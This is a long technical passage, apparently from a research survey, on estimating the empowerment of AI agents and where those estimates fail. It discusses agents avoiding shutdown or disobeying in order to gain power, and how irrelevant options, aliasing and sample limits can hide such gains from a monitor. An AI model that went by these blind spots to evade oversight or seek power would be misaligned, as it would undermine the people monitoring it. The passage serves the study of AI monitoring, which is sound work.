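*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) had already linked effective empowerment to the average reward of a person whom an AI system assists. Its bound holds for sufficiently long horizons and assumes that the person chooses better actions more often than worse ones, that the possible rewards cover the states evenly, and that the person could eventually reach every state. An agent at the hub fails the last condition because it can no longer get to "off". The newer bound doesn't need this condition, so it is more relevant to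 irreversible moves such as avoiding shutdown.

### Where the guarantee runs out

Knowing a minimum for each state isn't enough to tell which of two states is better. Ji and colleagues compare two states. From the first, an agent can reliably reach either of two outcomes. From the second, it can aim at any of three, but hits its target only 77% of the time. Empowerment is higher in the first state (1 bit versus 0.57 bits), but adaptability is higher in the second (0.95 versus 0.80).

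This reversal depends on how the rewards are scaled. The reference distribution is spread over three outcomes instead of two, which gives the rewards a larger variance. If every reward is uniform between 0 and 1, POWER is 0.667 with two reliable outcomes and 0.663 with three unreliable ones, so POWER and empowerment rank the two cases the same way. But a small change makes them disagree again. If the agent hits its target 80% of the time, the three outcomes give it more POWER (0.675) than the two reliable ones, but still less empowerment (0.66 bits).

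Continuous worlds cause a more serious problem. Suppose a robot arm can stop precisely at any of 1,024 positions within a millimetre of each other. With a discount factor close to 1, its empowerment is almost 10 bits, but for most purposes all these positions are equally good. In the general proof, K targets lie within a distance ε of some point, and the agent's empowerment is γ log₂ K. If the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, no two skills differ in expected reward by more than 2γε. Increasing K and shrinking ε towards zero therefore makes empowerment grow without limit while the benefit of choosing between skills disappears. A sensor with limited resolution keeps empowerment finite, but its value then depends on the sensor.

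The guarantee also weakens when goals depend more on some differences between states than on others. It shrinks with the square root of the smallest variance of the rewards in any direction, and vanishes if rewards never vary in some direction. For example, if every possible goal assigns the same reward to all four rooms, an agent at the hub has 2 bits of empowerment but gains nothing from its choice of door. Ji and colleagues prove that this can happen with any amount of information. An agent that maximises empowerment may also learn to control whatever is easiest to control and neglect the states that its eventual reward depends on.

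### From attaining goals to having influence

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) start from goals instead. They study a person whose options depend on an AI assistant, but the same mathematics applies to an AI agent whose options depend on its surroundings.

Their starting point is a measure of individual power from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. For each possible goal g, goal attainment C(g) is the probability that the agent would reach g if it pursued g, with an optional discount for delay. Individual power combines these probabilities:

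I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ.

The exponent ζ controls how much more weight individual power gives to reliable success than to many small chances of success. An agent that can achieve any of four goals with certainty has 2 bits of individual power, whatever the value of ζ. Heitzig and Potham prove that, with ζ = 1, individual power is at least as large as empowerment when a fully rational agent makes a one-step choice and every outcome is a possible goal. For example, at the hub where the chosen door opens half the time, individual power is 1 bit and empowerment is 0.21 bits.

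Ruiz-Serra and colleagues convert individual power into a more cautious figure, which they call a floor, and prove that

floor from goal attainment ≤ information revealed about the goal ≤ directed information from actions to trajectory ≤ empowerment.

The agent has one of N goals, which an observer considers equally likely. The trajectory is the sequence of states that the observer sees, and no trajectory fulfils more than one goal. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal and the trajectory, so it measures how much the observer learns about the agent's goal from the trajectory.

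The floor comes from Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain someone can remain if they usually guess correctly. Suppose the observer guesses that the agent wanted whatever goal it attained. If the agent attains each of four goals 90% of the time, this guess is right at least 90% of the time. The observer's remaining uncertainty is then at most 0.47 bits about whether the guess is wrong, plus an average of 0.16 bits about which of the other three goals is correct if it is. The observer started with 2 bits of uncertainty, so the trajectory must provide at least 1.37 bits of information about the goal.

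The next inequality uses Massey's converse, a 1990 result about communication with feedback. An agent's goal can affect the world only through its actions, so the trajectory can't contain more information about the goal than the actions transmit. Ordinary mutual information between actions and states doesn't capture this, because agents also react to what they see. For example, an agent might press a button whenever a light matches its favourite colour, while the light changes colour at random whatever the agent does. The light alone carries no information about the agent's favourite colour, but it does when combined with knowledge of whether the agent pressed the button. This dependence breaks the usual argument that information can only shrink as it passes along a chain. Directed information restores the argument by adding up, step by step, how much the actions so far reduce uncertainty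 about the next state, given the earlier states.

Empowerment is at the top of the chain because it is the largest directed information that any behaviour could produce. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a broad definition that lets the agent react to events and counts the whole trajectory. At the hub with four doors, all four quantities in the chain are equal if the agent's goal is equally likely to be any room and it always tries the matching door. Each quantity is 2 bits when the doors fully work and 0.21 bits when they half-work.

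An agent that follows a fixed, deterministic plan for each goal produces directed information only because its goals differ. With a single goal it produces none, and effective empowerment has the same limitation. Giving the agent several tasks helps, but not at steps that every task shares, such as the right turn at the fork that the agent must take to reach any of the four rooms. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this overlap "aliasing". If 100 goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, they can produce at most 1 bit of directed information. Aliasing is especially likely to hide power-gaining moves because they are useful for many goals.

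### Switches that don't matter and controls that do the wrong thing

High empowerment doesn't guarantee that an agent can achieve any of its goals. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' main counterexample, an assistant connects a person's controls either to the doors of four rooms or to a board of seven switches. The person wants to enter one of the rooms and has three steps. With the switches connected, the person can flip any one switch or do nothing at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. But none of the doors open, so the person can't achieve any goal. With the doors connected, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one. That gives only 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits, but the person can now achieve every goal.

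An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment would therefore connect the switches. Adding more switches or steps makes the difference as large as you like. The switches do give the person influence, so the empowerment measure is correct by its own definition. The problem is treating influence over anything at all as a substitute for the ability to get what one wants.

Goal revelation doesn't guarantee attainment either. Suppose an interface has one button for each of two goals, and each button works 90% of the time. Someone swaps the wires, so each button produces the other goal's result. A user who keeps pressing the original buttons never gets what they want, but the results still distinguish the two goals as well as before.

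| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Goal attainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven switches connected | 9.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Four doors connected | 3.70 | 2.00 | 100% |
| Two working buttons | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90% |
| The same buttons with swapped wires | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0% |

The swapped wires are less of a problem for a capable agent, which would soon notice the mistake and press the other button. Its goal attainment would then return to 90%. The switches are a more lasting problem because learning can't make them open a door.

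### How often the measures agree

Such examples could be rare, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random one-step environments with 50 states each. In every state, the agent had eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a possible goal. The agent always chose the action most likely to attain its goal.

The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.59 bits, goal revelation 0.50 bits and the floor from goal attainment 0.27 bits. States usually ranked in a similar order on all three measures. In a random pair of states from the same environment, the state with higher empowerment also had the higher floor roughly 79% of the time.

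The measures agreed less often about the single best state. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 58% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor were in 42%. Random picks from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time. The mismatches also tended to be small, since the state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

These worlds favoured agreement because every outcome mattered to some goal and no one had swapped the wires. As the worlds grew, the rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation (where 1 means identical rankings) fell from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and 12 actions. Realistic environments have far more states, and many differences between those states don't matter to anyone.

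### Four rooms with 16 light settings

Suppose each of the hub's four doors has a dial that sets the light in the room behind it to one of 16 levels. The agent chooses a door and a dial position in a single move, so it can bring about 64 outcomes. Its empowerment rises from log₂ 4 = 2 bits to log₂ 64 = 6 bits.

If goals depend only on which room the agent ends up in, the dials don't help the agent. It still gets the best of four independent rewards, so its POWER, as Turner and colleagues define it, stays at 4/5. If every combination of room and light level has its own independent reward, POWER rises to 64/65. The table also includes a locked room with 64 light levels.

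| Place | Empowerment (bits) | POWER if only the room matters | POWER if every light level matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked room with 64 light levels | 6 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Hub with four plain rooms | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Hub with 16 light levels per room | 6 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Empowerment can therefore raise false alarms. An agent that moves from the plain hub to the one with dials gains 4 bits of empowerment, but no additional ability to achieve any of its possible goals. Effective empowerment can be wrong in the same way. Suppose two agents visit all four rooms equally often, but one leaves the dial alone and the other turns it at random. The first scores 2 bits at the hub and the second scores 6.

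Irrelevant options can also hide a real gain in power. Suppose the locked room replaces "off" at the fork, and the agent is told to go there. If it disobeys and goes to the plain hub, its POWER for goals about rooms is 0.80, compared with 0.50 if it had obeyed, but its empowerment is 2 bits instead of 6. Comparing the agent with an obedient baseline, which separated necessary from excess power in the original example, therefore gives a score of −4 bits even though the agent has clearly gained excess power.

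Merging all the light levels into one state before computing empowerment restores the original figures of 2 bits for the hub and 0 for the locked room. But this requires a judgement about what matters, and the monitor may not know the agent's goals. If the dial controlled file permissions instead of lights, merging its positions would remove the differences that a monitor should see. A detector therefore needs some assumptions about goals, even though the formula for empowerment contains none.

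The chain implies that an agent with low empowerment can't reliably attain many different goals, and this inference doesn't require a judgement about irrelevant options. For example, an agent that can attain each of 16 non-overlapping goals 90% of the time must have at least 3.14 bits of empowerment, so an agent whose true empowerment is 2 bits can't do this. A low estimate doesn't establish such a limit, because variational estimates can fall well below the true value. Even a correct low figure doesn't rule out the ability to attain a few important goals. An agent choosing between two doors has just 1 bit of empowerment, even if one of them leads to the controls of a power station.

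## How empowerment is computed or estimated

The examples so far all used known transition probabilities. Someone monitoring a real agent rarely has these and must work from a simulator or from records of what the agent did. Several methods can estimate empowerment from these sources, but some estimate potential empowerment and others effective empowerment.

### Exact computation

When every action has a single outcome, potential empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, so computing it only requires counting them. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) did this in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* for a gridworld with five actions and a horizon of 32 steps. That horizon allows about 2 × 10²² action sequences, but a program can count the reachable squares without listing the sequences, by marking the squares one step away, then the squares one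 step from those, and so on. In 32 steps the agent could reach almost every square from almost any starting point, so empowerment was nearly the same across the grid. Schneider and colleagues therefore compute a separate capacity for each horizon and add them up, giving less weight to longer horizons.

Counting isn't enough when actions have uncertain outcomes. The standard tool is then the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972. It needs the probability P(s | a) of each future s after each action a, and it looks for the action probabilities p(a) that make the mutual information as large as possible. It usually starts with equal probabilities and repeats three steps:

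1. Average the futures over the actions: q(s) = Σ p(a) P(s | a).
2. Score each action by how far its futures differ from that average: D(a) = Σ P(s | a) log₂ [ P(s | a) / q(s) ].
3. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power D(a), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

D(a) is the state-action score defined earlier, computed for a trial distribution instead of the agent's policy. An action with a high score becomes more probable, which moves the average distribution over futures closer to the futures that action leads to and lowers its score. The process converges when every action with nonzero probability has the same score, which is the capacity.

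Suppose an agent can choose between two doors. The sound door always leads to room A, while the faulty door leads to room A or room B with equal probability. If the agent picks each door half the time, it ends up in room A 75% of the time. The sound door's score is log₂(1 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits, and the faulty door's is 0.208 bits. The multipliers in step 3 are 1.333 and 1.155, so the probability of picking the sound door rises from 0.5 to 0.536.

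| Round | Probability of the sound door | Score for the sound door (bits) | Score for the faulty door (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.536 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.559 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The capacity always lies between the current mutual information and the highest score, so after three rounds it must be between 0.320 and 0.359 bits. *The channel capacity of the ribosome* (2023), which applies the algorithm to a problem in biology, uses bounds like these to stop within a chosen distance of the capacity. Salge and colleagues describe a simpler rule of stopping when a round changes the result by less than some threshold. That is usually adequate, but a small change doesn't prove that the result is close to the capacity.

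The algorithm itself takes little compute unless the list of action sequences is long. To compute n-step empowerment, it must treat every sequence of n actions as a separate input. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) works out the observations each sequence would produce, then runs the algorithm for each state. The result is exact for the chosen horizon, but each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of actions. Five actions make 3,125 sequences over five steps and 9,765,625 over ten. With 400 possible final states, a table giving the probability of each final state after each ten-step sequence would hold 3.9 billion entries, and every starting state needs its own table.

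*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) calculates empowerment over three steps in a simulated taxi problem with 500 states. The taxi has six actions, so there are only 216 possible action sequences. Its empowerment ranged from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits. It was higher around a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the car, around the destination, because the taxi could do something there that it couldn't do elsewhere. The taxi also has to go to those places to do its job, so even an exact calculation gives high values to power that the task requires.

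One way to reach longer horizons is to discard most action sequences. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes a method that keeps the sequences that contribute most to empowerment and joins them into longer ones. The result can't exceed the true value, since removing options never increases capacity. But the method can miss a sequence whose early steps achieve nothing by themselves, like entering the first few digits of a door code.

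### Sampling and counting

If the probabilities are unknown, the obvious substitute is a count. Song and colleagues use one as a reference value in small games. They estimate the probability of a future s₊ after action a in state s as

N(s, a, s₊) / N(s, a),

the number of times that future followed that action, divided by the number of times the agent took the action there. Putting these estimates into the formula for mutual information, along with the agent's own action frequencies, gives effective empowerment. Running Blahut–Arimoto on them gives potential empowerment instead, but only for the actions in the data.

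If an agent always turns right at a fork, its logs don't show what would happen if it turned left. A simulator solves this problem if it can start from any chosen state and try moves that the agent wouldn't make. Song and colleagues do this for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three rods. They sample many continuations from a configuration, count the results, and run Blahut–Arimoto until a round changes the answer by less than a millionth of a bit. An accurate count from logs alone still gives a lower bound on potential empowerment, though that bound is zero for the agent that always turns right. The bound holds because, as Belikov notes, the information that a policy produces never exceeds potential empowerment.

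Counting also requires the same states to come up repeatedly, which is rare when the agent reads and writes text. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same position, but a program that compares strings treats them as different states. This can make the estimate too low or too high. If every description of the current state is unique, the data contain only one action per state and the estimate is zero. If only the descriptions of later states are unique, no two actions appear to lead to the same state, and the estimate rises to the full entropy of the agent's choice of action.

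Physical systems have a similar problem because a robot never returns to exactly the same position. Jung and colleagues handle this with a model that predicts a smooth probability distribution over the next state. They learn the model from observed transitions and feed its predictions back into it to look several steps ahead. To score an action, they draw sample outcomes from the model and average the logarithm in step 2 of Blahut–Arimoto over those samples. In simulations without randomness, they add a little noise. Otherwise, empowerment would count outcomes with even the tiniest differences as fully distinct, as with the robot arm's 1,024 positions.

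This method approximates potential empowerment for continuous states and a finite set of actions. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) argues that it is too slow for a robot to use while moving, because the sampling takes a lot of computation and the method must also search over action probabilities.

### Training a network to guess the action

In 2015, Mohamed and Rezende, in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid the table of sequences. They start from the form of mutual information that describes uncertainty about the action:

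I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s).

Here A is a whole sequence of actions and S′ is the state where it ends. The first term on the right is easy to compute because the experimenter controls how the sequences are chosen. The second depends on p(a | s′, s), the probability that the agent used sequence a given that it got from s to s′. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019) expresses empowerment directly in terms of this probability, but calculating this probability requires the same transition probabilities as before.

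Mohamed and Rezende replace it with a neural network, q(a | s′, s), that sees where the agent started and ended and guesses what it did in between. This network is the decoder. The KL divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's guesses can't be negative, so for every end state

Σ p(a | s′, s) log₂ p(a | s′, s) ≥ Σ p(a | s′, s) log₂ q(a | s′, s).

The left side, averaged over end states, is −H(A | S′, s). Substituting the right side gives the variational lower bound:

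I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log₂ q(a | s′, s).

The shortfall is exactly the average divergence between the true probabilities and the guesses, so a perfect decoder gives the true value.

An imperfect decoder can give a much lower estimate. Suppose the agent picks the sound and faulty doors equally often, which gives 0.311 bits. If it ends up in room A, the probability that it used the sound door is 2/3, and if it ends up in room B, it must have used the faulty door. A decoder that has learned these probabilities returns 0.311 bits. A decoder that assigns 90% probability to the sound door after room A, and to the faulty door after room B, returns 0.06 bits. With 99% in both cases, the bound is −0.67 bits, which is correct but useless. A low estimate may therefore mean that the agent has little influence or that the decoder is poor.

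The bound holds for any way of choosing sequences, so potential empowerment requires a search for the best one. *MOSAIC* (2024), a paper on recognising machine-written text, gives the formula behind this search. Capacity is a maximum over two things at once: the input distribution and a reverse channel that guesses the input from the output. Blahut–Arimoto improves the two in turn, using exact calculations. Mohamed and Rezende do the same with networks, in a loop:

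1. In the current state, draw an action sequence from a network called the source, carry it out, and record the final state.
2. Adjust the decoder so that it gives a higher probability to the sequence the agent used.
3. Adjust the source to favour sequences that the decoder can identify from their results.
4. Train a further output to predict the empowerment of the state, so that later estimates need only one pass through the network.

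The decoder predicts the actions one at a time, each based on the earlier ones, so computation grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. The networks can also take images as input. A black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible versions, too many to list in a table of states.

The method needs an environment in which it can try out actions. It approaches potential empowerment from below, using a bound that in expectation never exceeds the true value. The output in step 4 is only a prediction of that bound, so it can be too high or too low. Mohamed and Rezende compared the method with Blahut–Arimoto in mazes with up to 400 states and a horizon of five steps, and both gave the highest values in the same places. In a two-room maze, the line of best fit had a slope of 1 and lay about 0.12 bits below the exact values, with an R² of 0.90.

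Skill-discovery methods use nearly the same objective. The agent picks a skill z at random and follows the matching behaviour, and a decoder predicts the skill from the resulting states. The agent's reward is log q(z | s) − log p(z), which is high when the skill is easy to identify from those states. The average of this reward over skills is the same lower bound, with a skill in place of an action sequence. Schneider and colleagues list VALOR, VIC, DIAYN and DADS as algorithms of this type.

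Ji and colleagues point out that these algorithms increase the effective empowerment of a set of skills rather than find the potential empowerment of a state. With eight equally likely skills, the information can't exceed 3 bits, however many futures are possible in the environment. Training the decoder also requires knowing which skill the agent picked. The designers of a training procedure know this, but someone monitoring another developer's agent usually doesn't.

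### Treating the world as a linear channel

Physical systems allow a different shortcut. A small change in a motor command usually causes a roughly proportional change in where a robot ends up. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, therefore model the final state as

S′ = G(s) A + noise.

A is a list of all the commands over the horizon, and the matrix G(s) contains the effect of each command on each part of the outcome. The noise is normally distributed. The capacity of this kind of channel has a known solution in information theory, so computing it doesn't require enumerating command sequences or training a decoder.

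A standard operation, singular value decomposition, splits G into independent directions with strengths σᵢ. The agent has a limited amount of power P, which bounds the size of its commands, and must divide it into shares pᵢ. If the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction, the capacity is

C = max of ½ Σ log₂(1 + σᵢ² pᵢ), where the shares pᵢ add up to P.

This is a convex problem, so a search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The solution is called "water-filling" because it works like pouring water into a tank with an uneven floor. The floor is at height 1/σᵢ² in direction i, so the strongest directions fill first. With strengths of 2 and 1, the floors are at 0.25 and 1. One unit of power raises the water to 1.125, which puts 0.875 units in the strong direction and 0.125 in the weak one, for a capacity of 1.17 bits. Half a unit doesn't reach the higher floor, so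 it all goes to the strong direction and the capacity is 0.79 bits.

To learn G, Zhao and colleagues collect trajectories and cut them into a starting state, a sequence of commands and a final state. A network takes the starting state and outputs the matrix that best predicts the final state. For images, they first train networks to compress the images and the commands into short lists of numbers. The training penalises these networks for losing information and for producing lists that don't fit the linear relation.

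Zhao and colleagues found their method more stable than variational methods. They tested it on a simulated pendulum. A calculation from the pendulum's equations of motion shows that empowerment is highest in the upright position, and their estimate from images resembled the calculated map. Mohamed and Rezende's method didn't give the upright position a high value. Zhao and colleagues also applied their method to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a horizon of 64 steps.

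The paper describes the estimator as unbiased, but that depends on the channel being linear with normally distributed noise. Otherwise, the estimate can be too high or too low. Another problem is that the paper's formula has σᵢ where the standard one has σᵢ². In the example above, this would give 0.82 bits instead of 1.17. It can also reverse the order of two states. With one unit of power, strengths of 2.9 and 0 give a higher capacity than strengths of 2 and 2 under the standard formula, but a lower one without the squares.

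The size of the estimates is also somewhat arbitrary. A compression network can double all its outputs without losing information, provided that the network that reverses the compression halves them. The strengths in G then double while the assumed noise stays the same, so the estimate rises even though the agent has no more influence. Comparing estimates in bits between separately trained models is therefore risky.

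*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) calculates the matrix from known equations of motion instead of learning it. The matrix describes how small commands would change the final state of an otherwise uncontrolled system. The paper also extends the method to groups, where each agent's actions act as noise for the others. The agents take turns solving their own water-filling problems, given what the others are currently doing, until no agent's solution changes. The computation per round grows with the square of the number of agents, which was manageable for a simulated flock of 125.

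None of these methods is easy to apply to an agent that uses websites. Changing one character of a wrong password normally has no effect, so a method based on small changes would find no influence there, even if the correct password would give access to the whole system.

### Picking the true future from a batch

Contrastive estimation needs neither a model nor a simulator. A network looks at a situation c and a batch of K possible futures. One of these really followed, and the others come from elsewhere in the logs. The network gives each future a score f(c, s), and training pushes up the score of the true one relative to the rest. The objective, known as InfoNCE, is

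L = average of log [ exp f(c, s₊) / ( (1/K) Σ exp f(c, sⱼ) ) ],

where s₊ is the true future and the sum runs over the whole batch. If the network gives every future the same score, L is zero. If it always recognises the true future with complete confidence, L is log K, which is 8 bits for the batches of 256 that Song and colleagues use.

L is a lower bound on the mutual information between the situation and its future, for much the same reason that the decoder gives one. This time the network predicts which position in the batch holds the true future. L can't exceed the information that the batch contains about that position. That information can't exceed the mutual information between the situation and its future, because the wrong futures are independent of the situation.

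Empowerment requires one more step, because the information has to come from the action and not from the state. A robot in the kitchen will probably be near the kitchen a minute later whatever it does. The chain rule for mutual information separates the two contributions:

I(A; S₊ | S) = I(S, A; S₊) − I(S; S₊).

Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, therefore trains two sets of scores. One uses the state and the action, and the other uses the state alone. Because the data are text, a language model first turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, with similar lists for descriptions that mean the same thing. The estimate of effective empowerment is the average difference between the scores over the logged examples:

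Ê = average of [ f(s, a, s₊) − f(s, s₊) ].

Averaging only over the examples with a particular state and action gives the state-action score.

Each objective is a lower bound, but their difference is not, because underestimating the second quantity raises the result. Suppose the state and action together share 3 bits with the future and the state alone shares 2, so the true difference is 1 bit. Objectives of 2.8 and 1.5 bits are both valid lower bounds, but their difference is 1.3 bits, which is too high. Objectives of 1.8 and 1.9 bits are also valid, and their difference is −0.1 bits. DADS has a similar weakness because it predicts the future from the skill, subtracts a prediction that doesn't use the skill, and approximates both.

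EELMA's formula has a further source of error because it subtracts the scores themselves and not the two objectives. After ideal training, the scores are

f(s, a, s₊) = log [ P(s₊ | s, a) / P(s₊) ] + C₁(s, a)

f(s, s₊) = log [ P(s₊ | s) / P(s₊) ] + C₂(s).

Subtracting them removes P(s₊), which is hard to estimate, and leaves the ratio that defines empowerment, plus C₁ − C₂. These extra terms exist because InfoNCE only compares futures within a batch. If the network adds 0.5 nats (0.72 bits) to every future's score for a certain state and action, it still picks the true future just as often, and L doesn't change.

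Song and colleagues acknowledge that the leftover terms can bias the estimate when batches are finite. They say these terms vanish at the optimum as the batch grows, but the objective as printed doesn't guarantee this, because the added 0.5 cancels out at any batch size. They also wrongly call the estimate a lower bound in an appendix. The error may be small in practice, and in two simple games the estimates ranked states much as direct counting did. Anyone using the method elsewhere would need a similar check, because neither a high nor a low estimate is guaranteed to be accurate.

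### Potential empowerment from logs alone

Comparing an agent with a baseline policy requires an estimate of potential empowerment. Contrastive estimates from logs can't provide this because they reflect the policy that produced the logs. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of earlier log-based methods and offer what they describe as the first estimator of potential empowerment that needs only unlabelled records.

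Their method relies on a rule that links the distant future to the next step. If s′ is the state that follows action a, then

P(s₊ | s, a) = (1 − γ) × [1 if s₊ = s, otherwise 0] + γ × average of P(s₊ | s′).

A network trained to satisfy this rule can combine steps from different recordings. Suppose one recording shows an agent going from the fork to the hub, and another shows an agent going from the hub to the third room. The network can infer that a policy could lead from the fork to the third room, even if no agent ever made the whole trip.

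The method then creates a fixed number of skills and trains them, without running them, to lead to futures that the network can distinguish. The empowerment estimate is the information that these skills carry about the future. Garg and colleagues add noise to the actions for the same reason that Jung and colleagues add it to deterministic simulations.

They report that the resulting maps match intuition and that the estimates help agents explore in OGBench, a collection of simulated goal-reaching tasks. Existing estimators, including a version of EELMA adapted to continuous actions, did not work well in the same setting.

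The method still can't discover options for which the logs contain no evidence. A penalty keeps the invented skills close to recorded actions, so a door that no agent ever opened adds little or nothing to the estimate. If the penalty is weak, the network's predictions about untried actions are guesses. A monitor should therefore use records from many agents or tasks, because logs from the suspect agent alone may leave out the alternatives needed for the comparison.

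| Method | What it needs | What it yields | Guarantee | Largest setting in the work named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting reachable states | Known transitions without randomness | Potential empowerment | Exact | Gridworld, 32 steps (Schneider and colleagues) |
| Blahut–Arimoto | Known transition probabilities | Potential empowerment | Rises to the exact value, with a computable upper limit | 500 states, three steps (Jung and colleagues) |
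| Counting outcomes | Logs, or a simulator for untried actions | Effective empowerment, or potential with Blahut–Arimoto | Approaches the true value as data grow | Tower of Hanoi with five disks, 243 configurations (Song and colleagues) |
| Sampling from a smooth model | A known or learned model and a finite set of actions | Potential empowerment | Approximate, and only as good as the model | Standard continuous control tasks (Jung and colleagues) |
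| Variational bound | An environment to act in | Potential empowerment, from below | Lower bound in expectation | Image-based worlds with moving objects, five steps (Mohamed and Rezende) |
| Gaussian channel, learned | Trajectories | Potential empowerment | Correct only if the linear model is | Hopper robot, 64 steps (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Gaussian channel, calculated | Known equations of motion | Potential empowerment of each agent | Correct only for small commands | Flock of 125 agents (Shah and colleagues) |
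| Difference of contrastive scores | Logs | Effective and state-action empowerment | None, although each training objective is a lower bound | Simulated websites (Song and colleagues) |
| Skills trained on logs | Logs with varied behaviour | Potential empowerment for a fixed number of skills | None | OGBench tasks (Garg and colleagues) |

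## Why estimates become unreliable in large state spaces

On an open grid, an agent that makes 20 moves in any of four directions can end up on any of 441 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 441 ≈ 8.8 bits. If the state also includes the route, much as a browser keeps a history, each of the 4²⁰ possible sequences leads to a different state and the agent's empowerment is 40 bits. A program that knows the rules can calculate both figures. A monitor that has only recorded runs is unlikely to be able to confirm the second, because any realistic log contains almost none of the roughly 1.1 trillion sequences.

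### How much a sample can certify

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves that this problem extends beyond counting. It affects any method that turns N independent samples into a lower bound on mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever distribution the samples come from. With 50 or more samples, such a bound will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats in at least 96% of cases, even if the true mutual information is far greater.

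The proof depends on whether action sequences repeat in the log. If a log contains N sequences and none occurs twice, it may come from a world with a trillion possible sequences, but a world with a few dozen times N² equally likely sequences would usually produce no repeats either, so we can't tell the two worlds apart from the log. Mutual information never exceeds the entropy of the actions, which in the smaller world is about 2 ln N plus a constant. A lower bound that doesn't overestimate mutual information in the smaller world must stay below this figure, and it will be equally low in the larger world because the logs look the same.

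A stricter limit of ln N applies to methods, such as contrastive estimators, that treat mutual information as a divergence between true and shuffled pairs of actions and futures. Suppose an average of one in every N shuffled pairs is replaced with a true pair. A sample of N shuffled pairs has at least a one in four chance of containing no replacements, and then it looks just like the original data. But the divergence is now at most ln N, so a method that must reliably avoid overestimating it for the altered data too can't give an estimate above ln N. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) concludes that a reliable lower bound of this kind needs a number of samples exponential in the mutual information.

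For the agent with 40 bits (27.7 nats), the first limit means that certification needs at least about 86,000 samples and possibly more. The stricter limit requires 2⁴⁰ samples, or about 1.1 trillion. Under that limit, 10,000 recorded runs can certify at most 13.3 bits. Both results assume independent samples, but successive steps of the same run are not independent, so 10,000 steps from 50 runs provide less information than 10,000 independent samples.

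Neither limit applies if the monitor already has the probability of each action sequence. It can then calculate the entropy of the actions and needs only an upper bound on the uncertainty that remains about them once the outcome is observed. McAllester and Stratos show that estimating such a bound takes relatively few samples, because the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. Suppose the agent chooses uniformly among the 4²⁰ sequences, and a decoder trained on other runs correctly identifies the sequence in each of 1,000 new runs. If the decoder assigns 99% probability to its answer and 1% to the other sequences, McAllester and Stratos's formula gives a lower bound of about 37.5 bits on the mutual information between actions and outcomes, with 99% confidence.

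An experimenter who chooses the action sequences, as Mohamed and Rezende do, can use this shortcut. A developer who can read the agent's action probabilities can also use it for single actions. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses a language model's probabilities to estimate the action entropy of a person writing text, which is an upper bound on that person's effective empowerment. An outside monitor that has only logs can neither choose the action sequences nor read the agent's action probabilities.

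### Ceilings and noise

An InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of its batch size, which is 8 bits for a batch of 256. Doubling the batch size raises this limit by only 1 bit but quadruples the number of comparisons. An estimate of 40 bits would require a batch of about a trillion futures.

McAllester and Stratos compared several estimators on artificial data with known mutual information. They trained each estimator for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 fresh samples and used the true mutual information to choose its settings. MINE, in the table below, also compares true and shuffled pairs, but its estimates have no fixed ceiling.

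| True information (bits) | InfoNCE | MINE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 7.0 | 13.5 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 7.0 | 49.9 | 150.3 |

The last column shows results for the paper's own method, which trains one model to predict X alone and another to predict X from Y, then subtracts the second model's error from the first's. The resulting estimate can be too high or too low, and the models suited the data in this test unusually well. But the method also gave plausible results on text, with about 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and slightly below zero for shuffled pairs. A monitor could try the same approach by comparing how well a language model predicts an agent's later observations with and without being given the agent's action.

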